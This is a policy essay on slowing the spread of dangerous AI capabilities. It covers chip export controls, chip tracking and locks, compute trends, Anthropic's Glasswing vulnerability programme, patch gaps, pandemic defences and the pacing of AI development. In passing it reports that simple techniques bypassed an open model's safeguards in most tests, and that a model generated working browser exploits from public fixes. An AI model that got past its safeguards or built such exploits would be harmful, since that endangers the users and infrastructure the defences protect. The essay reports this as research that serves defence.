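Export licences are the main chip control in force. Before shipping a restricted chip to certain countries, a seller must apply to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China in this way since October 2022. In January 2026, BIS dropped its presumption that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to judge applications case by case (BIS, 2026).

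A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers large rentals of this kind, which BIS (2026) describes as a way around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a chip seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

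Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the threshold is about 760 chips. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers. It formally abolished an export control on model weights, which the government had announced in January 2025 but decided four months later not to enforce.

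A licence records where a chip is supposed to go, but the owner may later move or sell it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a register that would track each high-end chip from sale to disposal. The seller's licence would identify the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip some applications if they reported every resale and move. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the chips there with the register, while tamper-evident cameras recorded the equipment between visits. Officials would confirm that obsolete chips had been destroyed, so that nobody could report a chip as scrapped and then secretly sell it. The United States has no such register yet.

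### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its own location. A trusted computer at a known site sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, because a smuggler can slow the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after five milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres.

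Hendrycks and colleagues expect several trusted computers to be able to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. This is usually enough to identify the country, though not always near a border. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could answer the computers from a permitted country while the chip ran in a forbidden one.

In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, proposed circuitry of this kind and chip licences that expire. He is also a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of verification for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's progress to the indictment, a week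 earlier, of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to verify whether exported chips have gone somewhere forbidden. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company declarations and location signals from the chips as the options. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

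Cost to the government is unlikely to be an obstacle, since CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the spending needed at about $12 million through 2031. But a weak version of the requirement might achieve little. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits and doesn't require surprise visits, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the measure in the annual defence bill.

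Some technology for monitoring chips already exists. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes optional Nvidia software that can indicate which country a chip is in. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written testimony to the Senate by Nvidia's chief executive, describes another service, Fleet Intelligence, as a tool to help detect and prevent smuggling. Nvidia offers it free to owners of its data-centre chips, mainly for monitoring temperature, power use and faults. It can also check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with a chip, but only on the two newest generations.

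Owners choose whether to install this software, and smugglers have a reason not to. It could still help investigators if they had a list of the chips that should be reporting and followed up on any that were not. That would require something close to the register that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

### Chips that need permission

A stricter design would stop a chip from working unless an authority regularly renewed its permission. The chip would check itself for tampering and send the authority a signed report. If the report was satisfactory and nobody had reported the chip stolen, the authority would send a permit with an expiry date. A chip without a current permit would shut down or lose its most useful functions. DNA synthesizers that need approval for each run would work similarly.

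Hendrycks and colleagues suggest two further restrictions. A chip could connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster in secret. It could also run existing models but block training unless its owner had permission.

These controls are still designs. Nvidia's commercial chips already have secure areas that protect customers' data, and Hendrycks and colleagues think firmware updates could adapt them without redesigning the hardware. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) describes an early plan to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, but the Chip Security Act now before Congress requires only verification. If a shutdown system were compulsory, anyone who stole the authority's signing keys could turn off computers used by hospitals and banks as well as those used by smugglers.

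### From 10,000 chips to 16

Suppose that training a model that could give serious help with a biological attack takes 10,000 chips today. The table shows how many chips of the same price it would take in later years, at three of the rates of improvement estimated earlier.

| Years from now | 2.8-fold a year | Fourfold a year | 8.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,250 | 625 | 140 |
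| 3 | 440 | 160 | 16 |
| 4 | 160 | 39 | 2 |
| 5 | 55 | 10 | 1 |

At the fastest rate, the equipment needed shrinks from a data centre that satellites can see to a few racks. Sixteen chips would use about 24 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars. If the uranium requirement in Toner's example of ever-smaller nuclear weapons fell this fast, it would go from 25 kilograms to about 41 grams in three years.

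Compute correlates with test scores, but this difficulty remains because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given score. No comparable advance is rapidly reducing the uranium needed for a bomb.

Keeping the newest chips away from an attacker helps only a little. Part of the 8.5-fold gain comes from better hardware, so an attacker limited to today's chips would benefit only from the sixfold gain in algorithms. After three years, the attacker would need 46 chips instead of 16, and the number would fall to 16 about seven months later.

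The remote-access rule has the same weakness. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 760 chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about three and a half months. The rule could still stop Chinese companies from renting the much larger clusters they would need to compete with the leading American developers.

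Toner's main objection to the plan is that export controls are "useless" for preventing somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement. In the example, the number of chips needed falls to eight after 3.3 years at the fastest rate and almost seven years at the slowest. Toner considers export controls much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips. She also doubts that features built into chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

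Chip controls are far better at limiting frontier development than at limiting access to a fixed level of capability. Developers at the frontier use efficiency gains to build better models, so they still need enormous clusters. A cap on how many chips can connect to one another might stop a secret project with 100,000 chips, but it would not affect a group that needs only 16.

Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly point to the slowest column in reply. If many algorithmic gains work only at large scale, 16 chips may be far too few after three years, and controls could remain useful for much longer. Some attacks also need many chips to run models, regardless of how many were needed to train them. A criminal who wants thousands of AI agents to attack thousands of companies at once needs much more hardware than someone who wants advice about growing a virus.

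### Smuggled chips and older chips

Nvidia had long denied that smugglers were getting its most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with export rules.

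Much of the Senate's questioning of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the US government was investigating. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said he had learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written statement, Huang said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone.

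His admission is good evidence that chips get past licensing controls even when the seller employs a team to check its customers, but it doesn't show how many. It also concerns China, where buyers can pay for whole servers and the middlemen who move them. A terrorist group would have less money and fewer contacts, though it would also need far fewer chips.

How much smuggling is tolerable depends on what the controls are meant to prevent. Suppose sellers export a million chips and smugglers divert 1 per cent of them. A government trying to stop a rival from assembling several hundred thousand chips might consider that a success. But if 16 chips are enough for a dangerous training run, the 10,000 diverted chips could supply 625 groups.

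Chips already in use present a similar problem, because many have no means of verifying their location. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these chips' share of the total to shrink as owners replace them with more secure models. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every nine months and every new chip has a lock from now on, locked chips will provide 94 per cent of capacity in three years. But the other 6 per cent would be all of today's capacity, minus whatever had worn out. A small group could look for a few unlocked chips in a very large second-hand market.

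Developers can also train a model without a single large site. Chips that train a model together normally exchange results constantly, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before it sends an update over the internet. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters using machines on three continents, although the run used less than a thousandth of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

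The November rule covers some of this by counting data centres that operate as a unified whole as one. A customer who rented 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies might still avoid the licence requirement. Inspectors would find this harder to recognise than a single enormous building, though the customer would have to manage slower connections and separate billing from each company.

### How much time the controls buy

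If controls divide the number of chips a group can get by *k*, and the number it needs falls by a factor of *g* each year, the controls delay the group by

*D* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years

A group that can get only one tenth as many chips must wait an extra 1.1 years if *g* is 8.5, or 2.2 years if *g* is 2.8. If it can get only one hundredth as many, those delays double. Tighter enforcement therefore adds less time than one might expect, but an extra year could be valuable if governments use it well.

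Someone else can end that delay by publishing a model's weights. Published models have recently matched the best closed ones at hacking after four to seven months. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that publicly releasing a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction might be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists could use it too.

Chip controls might still delay the publication of open models. The leading open models in AISI's hacking tests came from Chinese companies, which need large clusters to train them, so limiting China's access to chips could slow these companies. The controls didn't prevent Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro in 2026. Nobody can observe when those models would have appeared without the controls, so the size of any delay is uncertain.

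Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability. When she presses other advocates of nonproliferation, she often finds that they also want a delay of a year or two. Hendrycks and colleagues are more ambitious. The fall in the number of chips needed for a given capability is a much stronger objection to a permanent barrier than to a temporary one.

### Controls on every chip

A government could respond by extending its controls to smaller and cheaper chips. Existing export rules focus on data-centre chips, which have relatively few owners, and the register Hendrycks and colleagues propose would cover only high-end chips. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year to households, schools and small businesses. If ordinary cards could run or train a dangerous model, the register would have to include much of the public.

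How much this would invade people's privacy depends on what the chip reports. A gaming card that proved only that it was genuine and in a permitted country would reveal little about its owner, but it would not stop an owner in that country from using it to plan an attack.

Preventing harmful uses of AI chips would require knowing what the chips were doing. A list of forbidden operations could not work as lists do in DNA screening, because a chip performs much the same multiplications whether a model is correcting an essay or writing malicious software. To tell these uses apart, a monitor would need to see the user's questions or the model's answers, including those that people had kept on their own computers for privacy. Monitoring every chip this way would be surveillance of the public.

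Shops could instead report only large purchases, such as the 44 gaming cards needed to hold Kimi K3. Nearly all customers buy one or two cards, so the authorities would have few records to check. But a patient group could split its order between shops or buy second-hand cards. The reports would also be useless once a dangerous model could run on a single card.

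## Building defences before a capability spreads

Chip controls might delay the spread of a dangerous AI capability by a year or two. If hospitals repaired their software and governments stocked up on respirators in that time, an attack might do so little damage that the authorities no longer had to watch everyone capable of carrying one out. Defences can also scale better than monitoring. When the number of people with the capability doubles, so does the work of vetting them, but a software flaw that has already been repaired needs no extra work.

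### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in leading AI models and becoming widely available. In hacking, this buffer has recently lasted four to seven months, and Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate is at the upper end of that range. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and some of them can use the leading models to prepare.

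Toner would lengthen the buffer in two ways. Limited delays, such as keeping the newest models private for some months before anyone publishes an equivalent, would postpone the date when everybody has the capability. Better forecasting would let defenders start work before any model has it, without restricting anyone's access to a model. If an open model normally catches up six months after the first closed model, a warning four months before the closed model has the capability and a two-month delay to the open one would double the buffer to a year.

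A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread, so they paid for work to harden infrastructure against cyberattacks. In biology, Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. The Cambridge laboratory trial later found that the models of mid-2025 helped novices modestly at most, so her judgement may have been premature. Such a mistake does fairly little harm if the defences take years to build, though repeated early warnings could lead people to ignore later ones.

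Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent attacks that do huge damage. Overhauling the computers that run power and water supplies could be extremely hard. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she is not optimistic about society's chances.

### Avoiding, resisting and repairing harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts defences by which step they interrupt on the path from an AI model to a disaster. A developer builds the model, people gain access to it, someone misuses it, the misuse causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Chip controls and limits on publishing weights act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three without changing the model.

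The paper applies this to terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid. Better detection of intruders and international agreements on prosecuting hackers could help society avoid the attack. If terrorists attack anyway, companies can defend themselves by using AI to repair flaws and by sharing information about attacks in progress. If the grid still goes down, backup generators keep hospitals running, engineers follow a restart plan they have rehearsed, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost.

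The paper makes no claim about how well any of these measures would work. A simple product shows how they might combine:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

Halving all three factors cuts the expected harm to an eighth, but if the number of attempts quadruples every year along with the capable population, the harm returns to its old level in 18 months. A defence lasts longer if it defeats every attempt for the same reason. Once a company removes the flaw that an attack depends on, the attack fails however many times people try it, and the attackers have to find something else.

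Society adapts by repeatedly identifying a risk, choosing a response, putting it into practice and measuring the result. The paper points out that putting a known remedy into practice can take decades, as it did with smoking. People may not know about the remedy, the responsible institutions may lack money or skilled staff, and countries may fail to coordinate. AI can speed up the search for a response, but this doesn't remove any of these obstacles.

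### One barrier or many

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nonproliferation is "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it. The damage would be greater if governments had relied on nonproliferation and neglected other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which spreads defences across many organisations so that one failure doesn't expose everyone.

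They also think governments would have to keep tightening a strict regime as capabilities spread. It might begin with checks before a model's release, then restrict open-weight models, and eventually limit where AI researchers can travel. They ask supporters of such a regime to say in advance where they would stop.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their main precedent from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies and governments paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and distributed repairs faster, rather than banning access to computers. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition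 was painful and that, for a time, teenagers could bring down major websites.

This precedent is less reassuring now that the newest models can turn a flaw into an attack. Amateurs using the older search programs still needed an expert for that step. The precedent also comes from an industry that can repair a product after selling it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect real danger for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which have weak defences today.

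Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have done little to build resilience because it requires so many people to cooperate. A legislature must provide money, agencies must work together, and thousands of local organisations must change what they do. By contrast, a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and the burden falls on businesses that many voters already blame for the risk. This explanation is plausible, but it also counts against their proposal, which depends on competent government and may fail without it.

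The two strategies are less distinct than the essay suggests. Its examples of resilience include screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, which are both chokepoints and differ from chip controls mainly in what they restrict. DNA screening leaves people free to use AI but blocks a later step that every attacker needs.

Older proposals for favouring defence concern which technologies to develop first. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, focused mostly on speeding up the protective ones in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His "defensive accelerationism" favours tools such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, which protect people without requiring a central authority to decide who can be trusted.

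Both proposals require people to predict a technology's effect on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy attack is compared with defence. This is easy for an air filter, which is almost useless as a weapon, but hard for a model that finds software flaws, because its effect depends on who uses it first and how quickly the software's owners respond. Buterin has conceded that defence may need more time. In a follow-up essay in 2025, he suggested having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two as a last resort. That would be far more drastic than the brief delays Toner supports.

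### Defences have to be in use

A vaccine that is still in a laboratory freezer protects nobody, and neither does a software repair that nobody has installed. The reply to the argument for temporary monitoring therefore works only if people are using the defences before the capability finishes spreading. If *B* is the length of the buffer, the condition is

*I* + *P* + *U* ≤ *B*

where *I* is the time needed to invent the defence, *P* the time to produce it, and *U* the time to get it into use. Take a defence that needs two months to invent, one to produce and nine to install. It would miss a six-month buffer by half a year. If AI reduced the invention to a single day, the defence would still take ten months.

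How widely a defence must be installed depends on the threat. If nine hospitals in ten repair a flaw, criminals can still attack the tenth. In an epidemic, by contrast, protecting a large majority can stop the disease from reaching the rest.

### A head start for software defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic limited early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, to selected organisations. This programme, Project Glasswing, is the clearest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. It began with about 50 partners, and *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June.

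The head start ended in August, about four months after Glasswing began, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

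Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software. The May figures in the table come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
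| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch, and attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than two months. Anthropic's more detailed ledger lists fewer fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counts 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the dashboard's count of 629 patched flaws includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report, and that only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in the ledger.

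Both counts leave out repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products. Those repairs don't appear in the ledger, so outsiders can't tell how much software Glasswing has protected in total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) records 2,736 public ledger entries in early September and 7,349 in early November, so most had been public for less than two months. But only 15 more flaws were marked "fixed" in that period. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, which may explain some of its harsh tone, though KIberblick found its individual figures correct.

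Finding flaws has become much faster than checking them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published in early October, reports over 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company had manually reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November the number of possible flaws had grown by roughly 9,000, to 37,966, while the number reviewed had grown by only a few hundred, to 6,376. The outside security firms that reviewed those 6,376 judged 94 per cent of them to be real, but that figure includes flaws already reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix.

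Anthropic now lets maintainers ask for unchecked findings, which leaves the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program that transfers data across the internet. According to Poireault, Stenberg had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were minor ones. VulnCheck lists the other nine as awaiting assessment. A volunteer who spends time rejecting false reports has less time to repair real flaws, so a large number of reports meant to help defence can slow it down.

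Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that security experts see repair as the bottleneck. In the condition above, Glasswing has greatly reduced *I* but done much less about *U*.

### From a published fix to a protected computer

Releasing a security fix creates a new danger until people install it, because an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Security specialists use the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

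Epoch AI tested how well an open model, GLM-5.3, could exploit this gap in the web browser Firefox, whose code is public (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available on that version's release date. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. An attacker could have read files on a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page.

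The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including the cost of preparing the experiments, so a criminal starting from nothing might pay considerably more than $1,000 for a first success. They also spent about $100,000 on attacks against Google Chrome, none of which worked. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better models or better instructions. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

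Actual attackers are fast too. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, an AI development tool, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in another tool, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Organisations respond much more slowly. The credit-rating firm Moody's found in October 2026 that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), this is because staff often need to test a patch in case it crashes the system, and many patches require them to shut the system down for a time.

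Software companies can shorten the gap. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to release. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027, other companies will have 30 days instead of 90 to repair a serious flaw before Anthropic publishes the details. The 90-day limit assumed that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in that time. Different models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping one secret protects people for less time.

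A 30-day limit may get a slow software company to act sooner, but a power station can't replace its equipment in a month. Anthropic accepts that some infrastructure will take longer and says it will agree a separate timetable in those cases.

Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. VulnCheck had tracked 442 of them by early November, about 0.5 per cent of the 93,450 flaws publicly catalogued this year, and found that attackers had exploited only two. This may be because the flaws were fixed early or because attackers have little interest in these particular programs. Some of the flaws are also so new that attackers may not have tried them yet.

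Whether repairs can keep up with attacks therefore depends on the software. A browser that updates itself every week can nearly keep up, and a faster release schedule might close most of the remaining gap. A hospital that needs three months to install a repair can't keep up when an attack takes a day to build. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient on its own, and the repair figures support that view.

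### Stopping a pandemic whoever starts it

There is more time to build biological defences, because few novices can yet turn good advice into a working virus. These defences also protect against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so money spent on them isn't wasted if no attacker appears. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, vaccines that work against many strains, and factories that can expand production quickly.

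These measures work by reducing the number of people each infected person infects. Suppose that number is three, that respirators would halve it, and that cleaner indoor air would cut it by 40 per cent. The table shows an outbreak from one infected person through ten rounds of infection, ignoring the immunity people gain along the way.

| Measures in use | People infected by each case | New infections in the tenth round |
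|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59,000 |
| Cleaner air | 1.8 | 357 |
| Respirators | 1.5 | 58 |
| Both | 0.9 | Fewer than one |

Both measures are needed to push the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, below one, so that the disease dies out. The calculation doesn't depend on who the attacker is or how many other people could carry out the same attack. A society that could hold the reproduction number below one would have much less need to identify everyone able to make the virus.

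**Early detection** gives every other measure more time. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days sooner has 1/32 as many cases. Laboratories can detect viruses in sewage even if no one who is infected visits a doctor. The US wastewater programme, which began in 2020, tests mainly for viruses already on its list, so it could miss a new one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal an unfamiliar virus but costs more. In 2025 the government proposed cutting spending on the programme from about $125 million a year, or roughly 37 cents per resident, to about $25 million.

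**Protective equipment** can be in use within days if it is already in a warehouse. In March 2020, US health officials estimated that a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion disposable respirators in a year, and the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of that. Hospital staff had to reuse equipment designed for a single shift. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters would need less storage space. Supplying one each to 50 million workers who keep food, power and hospitals running would cost $1.5 billion at an assumed $30 per respirator, excluding storage and spare filters. A government could probably buy that many within a few years, but factories couldn't make them in the first weeks of an emergency.

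**Cleaner indoor air** requires ventilation, filters or ultraviolet lamps that destroy airborne microbes. These work while people carry on as usual, so they can slow an outbreak before anyone notices it. Portable filters are quick to install. Putting two $200 machines in each of two million classrooms would cost $800 million, plus electricity and replacement filters. Rebuilding ventilation systems takes much longer, and owners often wait until they renovate. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but owners have to follow it only where an authority adopts it.

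COVID-19 vaccines show that designing a defence can take far less time than getting it to people. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and researchers designed an mRNA vaccine within days. The first volunteer received an injection in March. Britain authorised the first mRNA vaccine in December, 326 days after the sequence appeared, and by the end of 2021 only about half the world's population had completed a first course. Design took less than 1 per cent of that time, so an AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days.

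Since 2021 the G7 governments have supported a plan to have a vaccine ready for authorisation 100 days after a new threat appears. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, sought $3.5 billion for a five-year programme to meet this goal. Infections that double every week would still multiply about 20,000-fold in 100 days if nothing else slowed the disease. Some governments have also cut their support. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that was fastest to develop in 2020.

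In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's work on resilience "underwhelming", and these examples support that judgement. The sums are small compared with the trillions of dollars that COVID-19 cost. Respirators, air filters and sewage testing already exist, but they don't yet meet the condition for deployment because few of the people and buildings that would need them have them.

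### Whether biology favours the attacker

An attacker needs only one virus that spreads, while defenders have to protect everyone against viruses they may never have seen. The attacker can also choose where to release it, and Esvelt argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that a virus released in several airports at once could spread too fast for any vaccine. Software can be updated overnight, but a trial has to show that a vaccine is safe before billions of people take it. AI could make the imbalance worse if it helped attackers design viruses that evade existing immunity.

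This is a serious objection to relying on vaccines, but a weaker one to relying on respirators and clean air. Although an attacker can change a virus's surface proteins to defeat a vaccine, an airborne virus still has to travel in droplets or particles, and a filter catches particles of a given size whatever virus they carry. Physical barriers could therefore keep working against an unknown virus that defeats every drug.

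Respirators fail if people refuse to wear them or take them off to eat, and filters in offices don't protect families at home. A disease that spreads through sex, food or insects would bypass both. Esvelt distinguishes fast "wildfire" pandemics from "stealth" ones, in which people carry and pass on a virus for a long time before they fall ill. Detection by sequencing matters most against a stealth virus, because nobody would put on a respirator without knowing the virus was there.

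No country has ever put all these defences in place, so it is unknown whether attackers would keep their advantage against them combined. The COVID-19 pandemic shows how badly societies can respond when they have few respirators in stock and poor ventilation, but it is weaker evidence about how a prepared society would do. For now, the attacker's advantage comes less from biology itself than from small stockpiles and poorly ventilated buildings, and governments could afford to fix both.

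Timing is harder to judge. A stockpile that takes two years to build would probably be ready before most novices could make a dangerous virus, but better ventilation in most buildings could take a decade or more and might not be ready in time. Trained biologists may be able to make one much sooner than novices, so governments that plan around novices could start too late.

### How much one company's restraint adds

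AI developers can give defenders more time by slowing down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two such measures. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

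The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how long the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Research continues during the delay, so most of the work that leads to the next capability still goes ahead.

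Broader or longer measures do more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that AI companies may spend on making models more capable.

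| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one company's training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year for very rapid AI-driven progress | Larsen and Dean |

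All these figures come from the same group or its model, so they don't confirm one another, and Lifland says the waiting periods are highly uncertain. The milestones also differ, and most are well beyond the capabilities a hacker or terrorist would need. The comparison is still useful as a guide to scale. Postponing a single company's training run gains days, while limiting how companies use their computing power might gain a year.

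Competition explains why companies rarely do more alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing together. A developer that stops while its rivals continue loses sales and barely delays the capability.

Delaying a capability does not lengthen the buffer the way delaying its spread does. If a closed model and the open model that copies it both arrive three days late, the buffer between them is as long as before. Defenders gain three days for work they have already begun, such as installing air filters, but no extra time with a new model that attackers lack. Glasswing gave them that extra time, because Anthropic let defenders use a model before it gave the public access.

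The repair figures give a rough idea of how much such extra time helps. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws that Anthropic reported, or about three a day. At that rate, three extra days would produce ten more patches, with 4,458 reported flaws still waiting. An extra year would deal with only about a quarter of them. If maintainers worked four times as fast, they could clear the list in that year.
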